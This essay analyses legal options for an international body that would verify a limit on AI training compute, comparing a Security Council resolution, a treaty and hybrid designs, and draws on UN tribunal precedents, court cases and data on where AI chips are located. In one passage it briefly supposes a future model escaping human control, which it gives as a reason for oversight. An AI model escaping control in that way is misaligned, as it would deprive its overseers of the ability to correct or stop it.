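No customary rule limits AI training. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that international commitments on AI are soft law, which is not legally binding, and that states have kept the decisions for themselves. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN study of prominent international AI initiatives, which found that seven wealthy countries had joined all of them and more than a hundred states had joined none. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it contains general duties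 on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on training.

The resolution would therefore have to define which data centres and training runs it covers, what developers must show before they go ahead and when inspectors may stop them. A legislature makes these decisions when it regulates an industry.

The Council has imposed general rules before. States adopted a treaty against the financing of terrorism in 1999, but by September 2001 it had only four of the 22 ratifications it needed. Resolution 1373 made several of the treaty's main provisions binding on every UN member at once. Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, titled an article about the resolution *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002).

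Defenders of this practice start with the Charter's text. Article 39 refers to "any" threat, Article 41 leaves the choice of measures open, and neither limits the Council to a particular country or crisis. Some dangers come from private groups that can move to whichever state has the weakest laws, so a treaty is of little use until almost every state has joined. States also largely accepted resolution 1373, and every UN member eventually sent at least one report to the committee that monitors it.

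Opponents answer that the Charter gave the Council responsibility for emergencies and the General Assembly the task of encouraging the development of international law. Matthew Happold, a legal scholar, argued in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers in resolution 1373 because it laid down general rules of unlimited duration, while the Charter lets it respond only to specific situations. Another objection is that Council legislation treats states unequally, because a permanent member can veto any rule it does not want to follow, while the other 188 members can be bound without their consent.

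Governments made the same points when the Council debated resolution 1540 in April 2004. India warned that law-making under Chapter VII could upset the balance between the Council and the Assembly. Pakistan questioned whether a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should oversee other states' weapons controls. Some delegations accepted the resolution as an exceptional way to fill a gap that no treaty covered. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted in favour, and the resolution passed unanimously.

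The international lawyer Stefan Talmon took a middle position in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), arguing that the Council may impose general duties only if they are necessary to maintain peace and proportionate to the threat. This view fits the practice best, since the Council has legislated rarely, and mostly on subjects where states already agreed on the basic prohibition.

An AI inspectorate would go further than resolutions 1373 and 1540. Under those resolutions, governments write the detailed laws and report to a committee of Council members. The committee's experts visit only with the government's agreement and cannot give orders to a bank or laboratory. The proposed inspectors would apply the Council's own rules to companies without a national law in between. Governments also disagree about whether anyone should limit AI training at all, whereas almost none defends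 the financing of terrorism.

The objection that new law unfairly punishes people for past acts is weaker for an inspectorate than for a court, because an order to stop a training run concerns what the developer does next. The same unfairness would arise only if the Council punished companies for runs they had finished before the resolution.

The Council would need less new law if it gave the inspectorate a narrower task. Resolution 1540 already requires states to keep private groups from developing biological weapons, and to control related technology covered by relevant treaties or national control lists. Inspectors who checked only whether a model could give substantial help with such weapons would be enforcing a prohibition that states already accept. Amodei suggested to the Council that all countries could agree to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons. A general power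 to stop training because a future model might escape human control has no comparable basis, and the Council would have to defend it as legislation.

### A permanent regulator and a temporary power

The ICTY was to last until peace returned to the former Yugoslavia, but nobody can say what would restore peace in the case of AI. The danger comes from knowledge and computer chips, which will not disappear, and the danger may change with each new generation of models.

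In practice, the Council's temporary bodies can last a long time. According to UN News, the counter-terrorism machinery the Council built under resolution 1373 was 25 years old in September 2026, a year older than the ICTY was when it closed. The resolution 1540 committee began with a two-year mandate, which the Council has extended several times, most recently until November 2032. A court would have difficulty calling an AI inspectorate unlawful just because the Council kept renewing it.

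A permanent regulator, by contrast, would do mostly routine work, such as checking records and approving training runs that raise no concern. If the Council made the body permanent from the outset, it would in effect be declaring a permanent emergency. The finding of a threat would then no longer limit the Council's power, because that power would continue however much safety improved. The ICC's drafters saw the same problem in 1994 and chose a treaty.

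The Council would be in its strongest legal position if it gave the inspectorate a mandate of a few years and reassessed the threat before each renewal. However, any permanent member could then veto a renewal. The Council could instead let the mandate continue by default, like the Residual Mechanism's, and require regular published reviews of whether the threat remains. Without serious reviews, the mandate would look less like a response to a threat as time passed.

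### What a company could do about a stop order

The Tadić judges discussed the right to a court "established by law" because Tadić faced prison. An inspectorate that convicts nobody does not have to be a court. But human rights law also gives people and companies a right to a court hearing when an authority decides their civil rights. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights held that a Swedish restaurant company was entitled to such a hearing after the authorities revoked its licence to serve alcohol. A company that had to abandon a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would have at least as strong a claim to one.

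The case of Yassin Kadi shows what can happen when the people targeted by a Council measure get no such hearing. In October 2001 a Council committee added Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The European Union froze his assets under a regulation that carried out the Council's decision. Nobody showed him the evidence, and he could not appeal to any court or independent official at the UN.

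In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and to Al Barakaat, a foundation based in Sweden. Governments had defended the freeze by relying on Article 103 of the Charter, which gives duties under the Charter priority over duties under other treaties. The judges ruled that no international agreement can remove the basic rights on which the EU's own legal order depends. They found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to effective judicial review and, because of how it had proceeded, to property.

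The judgment left the authorities considerable freedom. The court accepted that they could freeze assets without warning, since a suspect who knew in advance could move the money, but they had to give reasons afterwards and let a court check them. The judges also left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. When the case returned in 2013, after the Council had taken Kadi off its list, the judges added that enough evidence had to support at least one of the reasons. They allowed for secret evidence, which a court could examine without disclosing all of it to the person concerned.

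A European AI company could use the same argument against an EU or national measure that enforced a stop order. Inspectors might well be allowed to halt a run first and explain later, because a developer with advance notice could copy the model elsewhere. They could also withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. But if the company never learned why it had to stop, or had no independent body to hear its objection, a European court would probably not uphold the measure.

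Courts have applied similar reasoning to companies outside the EU. In 2003 the Council ordered states to seize the assets of senior officials of Saddam Hussein's government and of companies they controlled. Switzerland moved to seize the assets of an Iraqi man, Khalaf Al-Dulimi, and a Panamanian company he managed, and the Swiss courts refused to examine whether they belonged on the Council's sanctions list. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland. It held that national courts must at least be able to check that a listing is not arbitrary, unless the Council has clearly excluded such a check.

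This pressure led the Council to change its procedure. In December 2009 it created the post of Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to leave the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the committee decides unanimously to keep the name or a member refers the case to the full Council. The Council could give AI companies a similar reviewer from the start, although the review would have to be much faster. Kadi could get his money back after eleven years, but a developer that wins its case after a year may find that its rivals have overtaken it and its model is worth little.

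Enforcement would be a different problem in the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies. An American court generally cannot enforce a Council resolution unless Congress has made it part of domestic law. A federal appeals court reached that conclusion in 1976 when it refused to enforce a resolution on Namibia. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out Article 41 measures by restricting economic relations and communications with foreign countries. That power probably does not extend to an American company's data centre in Texas.

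Even with a new law, inspectors would have to respect the US Constitution, which takes precedence over treaties. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled for an Idaho plumbing and electrical business that had refused to admit a federal safety inspector without a warrant. An international inspector would probably also need the company's consent or a warrant. The United States would still breach the Charter by keeping inspectors out, but its courts would have no basis for letting them in until Congress passed the law.

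## Choosing and drafting the legal basis of an AI oversight body

Suppose states want a body to verify a single rule: nobody may use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train an AI model. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one calculation, such as a multiplication, and the total used in training roughly indicates how capable a model will be. The body's inspectors would locate large clusters of AI chips, check what they were computing and report any training run over the limit. National authorities would then have to stop it.

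This is a narrower job than halting any training run that inspectors consider dangerous, but it still needs a legal basis because no international rule limits AI training today.

### How many sites the limit covers

The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has a precedent in an executive order by President Biden, which required American developers to report training runs above it. Treaty proposals mostly set lower limits. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

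The lower the limit, the more places inspectors have to watch. Analysts often measure AI computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips run at half that speed in practice, 100,000 H100s would take about 23 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while only 1,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time.

According to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, companies had built or were building just over 60 very large AI data centres by July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s, or a little under 200,000 each on average. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ could therefore start with dozens of sites, although a developer might try to split a training run between smaller sites linked by a fast network. A limit of 10²⁴ would mean inspecting far more buildings. Only three of the 60 largest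 sites are in China, so inspectors would spend most of their time in the United States, and American negotiators are likely to take that into account.

### Where the computing power is

According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The remaining 18 per cent or so is divided between ICC members, such as Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU countries, and states outside the court, such as India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

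The table shows how much a treaty would cover with three different memberships. The low figures assume that all of the remaining 18 per cent is outside the ICC's membership, and the high figures that all of it is inside. The working estimate splits it equally, which is only an assumption.

| Members of the treaty | Low | Working estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ICC's 125 members | 0% | 9% | 18% |
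| The ICC's members and the United States | 72% | 81% | 90% |
| The ICC's members, the United States and China | 82% | 91% | 100% |

The first row looks worse on more recent figures. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. If China still took about 10 per cent, a treaty limited to the ICC's members could have covered at most the remaining 12 per cent.

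China's share is the least certain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's separate data on computing clusters as a lower bound. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives China 15 per cent and the United States 75, which would leave only about 10 per cent for all other countries. This uncertainty does not change the ranking of the three memberships.

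These totals probably overstate the ICC members' share of the computing power that a limit on the largest training runs would cover. Most AI computing power does not go to the most advanced models, according to Epoch AI. When the writer Dror Poleg charted the computing power used to train the notable models in Epoch's database, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

The share outside those two countries may grow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of almost 24 gigawatts in six countries. About 10 gigawatts are planned in South Korea, Canada and Brazil, which belong to the ICC, and 13.5 in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, which do not. Developers may never finish some of these projects, but an oversight body with the same members as the ICC would not cover more than half of this planned capacity.

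A treaty whose members hold 91 per cent of the world's AI capacity may still not be enough, because a limit fails if even one cluster outside the treaty completes a prohibited run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100s, though rapid growth has probably already made that figure too low. The remaining nine per cent is about 1.5 million H100s, enough for fifteen clusters of 100,000 if their owners brought the chips together.

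### Why the veto leads back to the same states

A Council resolution binds all 193 UN members, even those that would refuse to join a treaty, but it cannot pass if the United States or China votes against it. These are the same two countries without which a treaty would cover less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

The Council route also depends on Britain, France and Russia, but it extends the duty to countries outside any treaty, which hold between none and 18 per cent of computing power. This helps if Gulf states or India refuse to join a treaty. The Council route is worse than a treaty if Russia vetoes a resolution that Washington and Beijing both support, since they could have signed a treaty without Russia.

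One advantage of a resolution is that a reluctant permanent member can let it pass by abstaining. Joining a treaty is much harder for the same government. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must normally approve a treaty. However, a president who avoided the Senate by going to the Council would still need an act of Congress before inspectors could enter an American data centre.

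### Three designs for the body

The Security Council could create the body by resolution and write the limit itself, or states could found the body by treaty. States could also combine the two by letting the Council extend a treaty body's inspections to a particular state that has not joined, as the Council extended the ICC's jurisdiction to Sudan and Libya.

| | Council resolution | Treaty | Treaty with Council referral |
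|---|---|---|---|
| **Legality** | Disputed, because the Council would be writing a new rule for an industry | Secure for members | Secure for members; each referral needs a finding of a threat to the peace |
| **Reach** | All UN members in law | About 9% of computing power with the ICC's members, 91% if the United States and China join | The same, plus any state the Council refers |
| **Cost** | Shared by all UN members, if the General Assembly agrees | Paid by members | Paid by members, unless the Council accepts UN funding for referrals |
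| **Durability** | Depends on whether the mandate continues or expires by default | Members can leave one at a time | Members can leave, but the Council could still bind them |

A resolution is best suited to an emergency. After a serious incident, governments might have only weeks to stop the largest training runs, and a resolution could bind every state on the day the Council adopted it. The Council would be responding to an identified danger, and it could limit the order to a year while states negotiated a permanent arrangement. The time limit would answer much of the objection to Council legislation, which concerns rules of unlimited duration.

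A treaty is better suited to routine inspection. Governments can negotiate technical details, protect their secrets and change their own laws before inspections begin. A treaty body can also start small. Scholefield and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. States approved its statute in 1956 and expanded its role through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

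Even a treaty without the United States would have some use. Its members could require American companies to submit to audits before selling AI services in their markets, as the EU already bars products that break its AI rules from its market. The audits would give members information and bargaining power but would not let them verify a worldwide limit on training.

Referral to the Security Council deals with the remaining states. If inspectors learned that a non-member was building a cluster large enough to break the limit, the Council would be considering a specific danger in a specific place, and its powers are least disputed in such cases. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows its executive council to bring serious violations to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

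Security Council referral would not work against a permanent member or a state that a permanent member chose to protect, as Russia and China protected Syria in 2014. The Darfur and Libya referrals also gave the ICC work without funding it, and asked most states to cooperate but did not require them to. An AI treaty could avoid the funding problem by letting the body decline a referral that came without funds. The treaty could not force the Council to give inspectors better terms, but it could state what they needed.

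### A procedure for choosing

A founder can choose between the designs by taking these questions in order:

1. **Have the main states agreed on what to limit?** If they have not, they should negotiate the rule first. The Council is on firmer ground when it enforces a prohibition that states already accept.
2. **Will the United States and China both admit inspectors?** If either refuses, no legal basis will produce a body that can verify the limit. The willing states can still agree on audits and reporting by the companies in their territory.
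3. **Can the world wait for ratification?** If it cannot, the Council should impose a temporary limit and set a date for a treaty to replace it.
4. **Could a state outside the treaty carry out a prohibited run?** If so, the treaty needs a path to the Council, and its members need common controls on the export of chips.
5. **Must the body survive a change of government in its main members?** If so, its permanent powers belong in a treaty, and the Council should have only a supporting role.

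As of December 2026, the procedure stops at the first question for the limit of 10²⁶, because the United States opposes global governance of AI and the major powers have not agreed on any limit. If Washington and Beijing changed their minds, the remaining answers would favour a treaty with Council referral, because the danger has no obvious end date and a few countries could defeat the treaty by staying outside it. The body would also rely on the most disputed use of Council power only as an exception, not as its foundation.

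### What existing proposals choose

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI far beyond human abilities could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because a limit on computing power achieves little if developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it.

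Its chip rule is much stricter than enforcing the 10²⁶ limit would require. Owners could keep no more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about four years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule would make secret training very slow, but it would also bring many small clusters under inspection.

The draft gives control to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which runs the inspections and proposes changes to the rules. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions, so two states would initially hold vetoes, compared with five in the Security Council.

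Scher and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China would accept the agreement without control over it, and a small council can react quickly. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve in writing before a run above 10²² FLOP could start, so each country would have a direct check on the other. Both countries would also keep using their own intelligence services, and the technical body could not withhold information from either.

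The veto causes more trouble when the United States or China is the suspect. Article X of the draft requires consensus in the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. An AI treaty should copy that rule, or at least deny a vote to the state under suspicion.

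Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" with a lighter structure. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test models above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make sure development paused. Accredited private auditors could check a company's security and management. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models. It could not work without the United States and China.

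This proposal asks governments to give up less and builds on existing institutions. The British and American institutes have already tested models together. But an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so American officials would judge American companies, Chinese officials would judge Chinese ones, and each government would have to trust its rival's findings. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that states may be suspicious of one another and suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections. A binding limit should require inspections by such an institution.

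Their review also covers alternatives to a detailed treaty. Some researchers favour a framework convention, which sets general duties first and adds specific ones through later protocols. Robert Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that certifies countries, with certified countries restricting trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Others consider any new treaty unrealistic and would build on voluntary standards. These routes could prepare governments for a limit, but none alone gives an inspector the right to enter a data centre.

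### Which states must ratify

The Rome Statute required ratification by any 60 states to enter into force. With the same rule, an AI treaty could enter into force while almost no large training runs were under its control. Scholefield and colleagues say that the United States and China must take part, but do not make this a condition for entry into force. An AI treaty should include that condition.

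Naming too many states is also risky. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force. The Paris climate agreement instead required 55 parties responsible for 55 per cent of emissions. On Epoch's figures, all countries other than China together hold about 90 per cent of computing power, so a similar rule would need a threshold above 90 per cent to guarantee that China joined. Governments would also argue about who measured the shares. It is simpler to name the United States and China and require a modest number of other ratifications.

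Delay matters more for AI than it did for the ICC. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continued for the four years the Rome Statute took to enter into force, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about fortyfold. The founders should therefore agree to declare their chips and apply the limit provisionally from the day they sign.

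Taiwan needs a separate arrangement. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, but Taiwan is not a UN member and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Leaving the treaty

The ICC's one-year notice period protects cases that the court has already started. An AI inspectorate would need protection against what a withdrawing state does later. A state could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a month, then withdraw from the treaty and keep the model. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

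A year's notice of withdrawal is reasonable if inspectors stay until the last day. The treaty should forbid a departing state from moving or reconfiguring its chips during that time, and let other members immediately suspend chip exports to it. Notice should also trigger a report to the Security Council, because the Council could keep the limit in force for that state unless a permanent member vetoed it.

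Legal notice would do little to protect other countries if the chips stayed in place. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft might leave other countries too little time to react if a state broke the agreement, because it lets existing chips remain in use. They estimate that dismantling those chips might lengthen that time to a decade or more, but this would sacrifice the uses of AI that the draft tries to preserve.

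### Paying for the body

Sierra Leone's court ran short of donations, and the ICC's largest contributors held down its budget. An inspectorate needs assessed contributions, and its budget should continue at the previous year's level if members cannot agree on a new one. A member should lose its vote after falling six months behind on its contributions, not the roughly two years that the Rome Statute allows.

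Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council's members fund the regular budget. The only members at first are the United States and China, so they would pay for a system that they control. This arrangement is simple and spares poorer countries the cost. But one late payment could halve the body's income, so it would need a reserve that covered at least a year.

An inspectorate as expensive as the ICC would cost little compared with what the AI industry spends. America's largest technology companies are spending some $670 billion on computing clusters in a single year, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The inspectorate would cost less than a thousandth of that. Governments could easily recover the money through a levy on large data centres, as long as they collected it themselves and no company paid the inspectors directly.

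### How long the limit lasts and who can change it

An AI body's mandate should continue by default, as the Residual Mechanism's does. Scher and colleagues would keep their ban until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest that one sign of this would be several years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Because the Executive Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block the lifting of the ban.

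But a fixed limit weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that would have needed about 81 times as much at the start.

The treaty must therefore let someone lower the threshold without a new round of ratifications. The Rome Statute's seven-eighths rule for amendments would be far too slow. In the 2025 draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once in an urgent case, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. This is fast, but either country can block a permanent reduction. A better rule would lower the threshold every year by a formula in the treaty unless the members agreed to keep it, so that neither country could block a reduction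 alone.

### Who reviews the body's decisions

An AI treaty should expressly provide for review, which the founding texts of the ICTY and the Lebanon tribunal failed to do. Article XI of the 2025 draft sends disputes between governments to the Executive Council, which can also decide that a state has broken the agreement and call for sanctions. The same two governments would therefore make policy, approve inspections and judge violations, and a company would have no hearing of its own.

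A small panel of judges with technical advisers would be fairer and make national courts less likely to refuse to enforce the body's orders. The panel could let an order take effect at once and rule on it within two weeks. It should be able to cancel a single order without closing the body, and only governments should be able to challenge the treaty body's powers as a whole.

### Foreign companies and foreign sites

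The ICC can try a non-member's citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory, a rule the United States has opposed since 1998. An AI treaty would raise the same dispute if the United States had not joined and an American company owned a data centre in a member state such as Japan or Ireland. The host country would have a strong legal position, because governments routinely inspect foreign-owned factories and inspecting computers does not involve putting a foreign official on trial.

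Practical control is harder to establish. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) cautions that a government does not control an activity just because it takes place on its territory or because the company is headquartered there. The company's code may be on servers in another country. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, so a company might need a licence from Washington before it could answer an inspector's questions.

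The treaty should therefore cover every large site on a member's territory, whoever owns it, and every large site that a member's companies own abroad. The second rule would extend the treaty's coverage considerably if the United States joined, since five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Members should also exempt disclosures to inspectors from their export laws.

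The rules should also cover customers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not show who is using it, because companies rent out computing power over the internet. Scholefield and colleagues would make cloud providers identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses. Scher and colleagues consider a prohibited research project in which a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and their draft makes each government responsible for the part within its jurisdiction. A limit on training should divide responsibility in the same way.

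Under the 2025 draft, non-members would lose access to AI chips, and members could attack their facilities as a last resort. Article XII bases such attacks on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and mentions an appeal to the Security Council among the steps to try first, except in an emergency. This legal basis is weak because the Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that never joined it. Members can lawfully agree to stop selling chips, but they need the Council's authorisation to use force against a country that has not attacked anyone. This is another reason for a treaty to include a way to bring matters to the Council.

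### Sanctions and suppliers

An AI body that depended on American cloud services would be even more exposed to sanctions than the ICC, especially if the United States left after learning how the inspections worked. Each member should promise not to sanction the body or its staff for official work, and should stay bound by that promise for several years after withdrawing. The host country should guarantee the body a bank account that does not rely on dollar payments.

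No clause can replace equipment, however, so the body should own its inspection devices, keep spare parts in more than one country and be able to run its software without a supplier's permission. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and the body could not easily find a second source. It should therefore prefer methods that need little computing power, such as seals, power meters and random checks of a cluster's records. Under the 2025 draft, officials could test models either at the technical body's own facilities or on monitored clusters. Using its own facilities would better protect the body's independence but cost more.

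The network of national institutes that Scholefield and colleagues propose would be harder to paralyse because it would have no single bank account or supplier. But each institute would answer to its own government, which would make the network easier to divide.

### Where the comparison with the courts fails

The ICTY and the ICC judge individuals for crimes that have already happened, so they can wait for a suspect. Serbia arrested Ratko Mladić eighteen years after the Council created the ICTY, and the tribunal could still try and convict him. But an inspector who gained access to an AI developer eighteen months late might find that the developer had already finished the model and copied it to another country.

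A court can be useful even if some states don't join. Each new state party to the ICC gives it jurisdiction over more crimes, even if the largest powers stay outside. A worldwide limit on AI training gains less steadily from each new member, because developers can move to countries it does not cover. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they thought the next country would take a couple of years to catch up. That might be long enough to bring in more states, but it would not be a permanent solution.

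In some ways, inspecting AI data centres is easier than catching war criminals. War criminals can hide in villages or serve in governments, while a cluster of 100,000 chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity. A few companies own most of the capacity and want to keep selling their products, so regulators have leverage over them that prosecutors rarely have over a fugitive general. Governments also have a reason to accept inspectors if that is the only way to get inspectors into a rival's data centres, an exchange the ICC cannot offer its members.

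Independence also means something different for an inspectorate than for a court. Judges lose their authority if governments decide who is guilty, but an inspectorate may depend on governments for intelligence and for experts who understand the most advanced chips. The United States and China would probably trust their own inspectors more than neutral ones. The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate are therefore better models for daily verification than either court. Both inspectorates started from treaties and can take serious violations to the Security Council.
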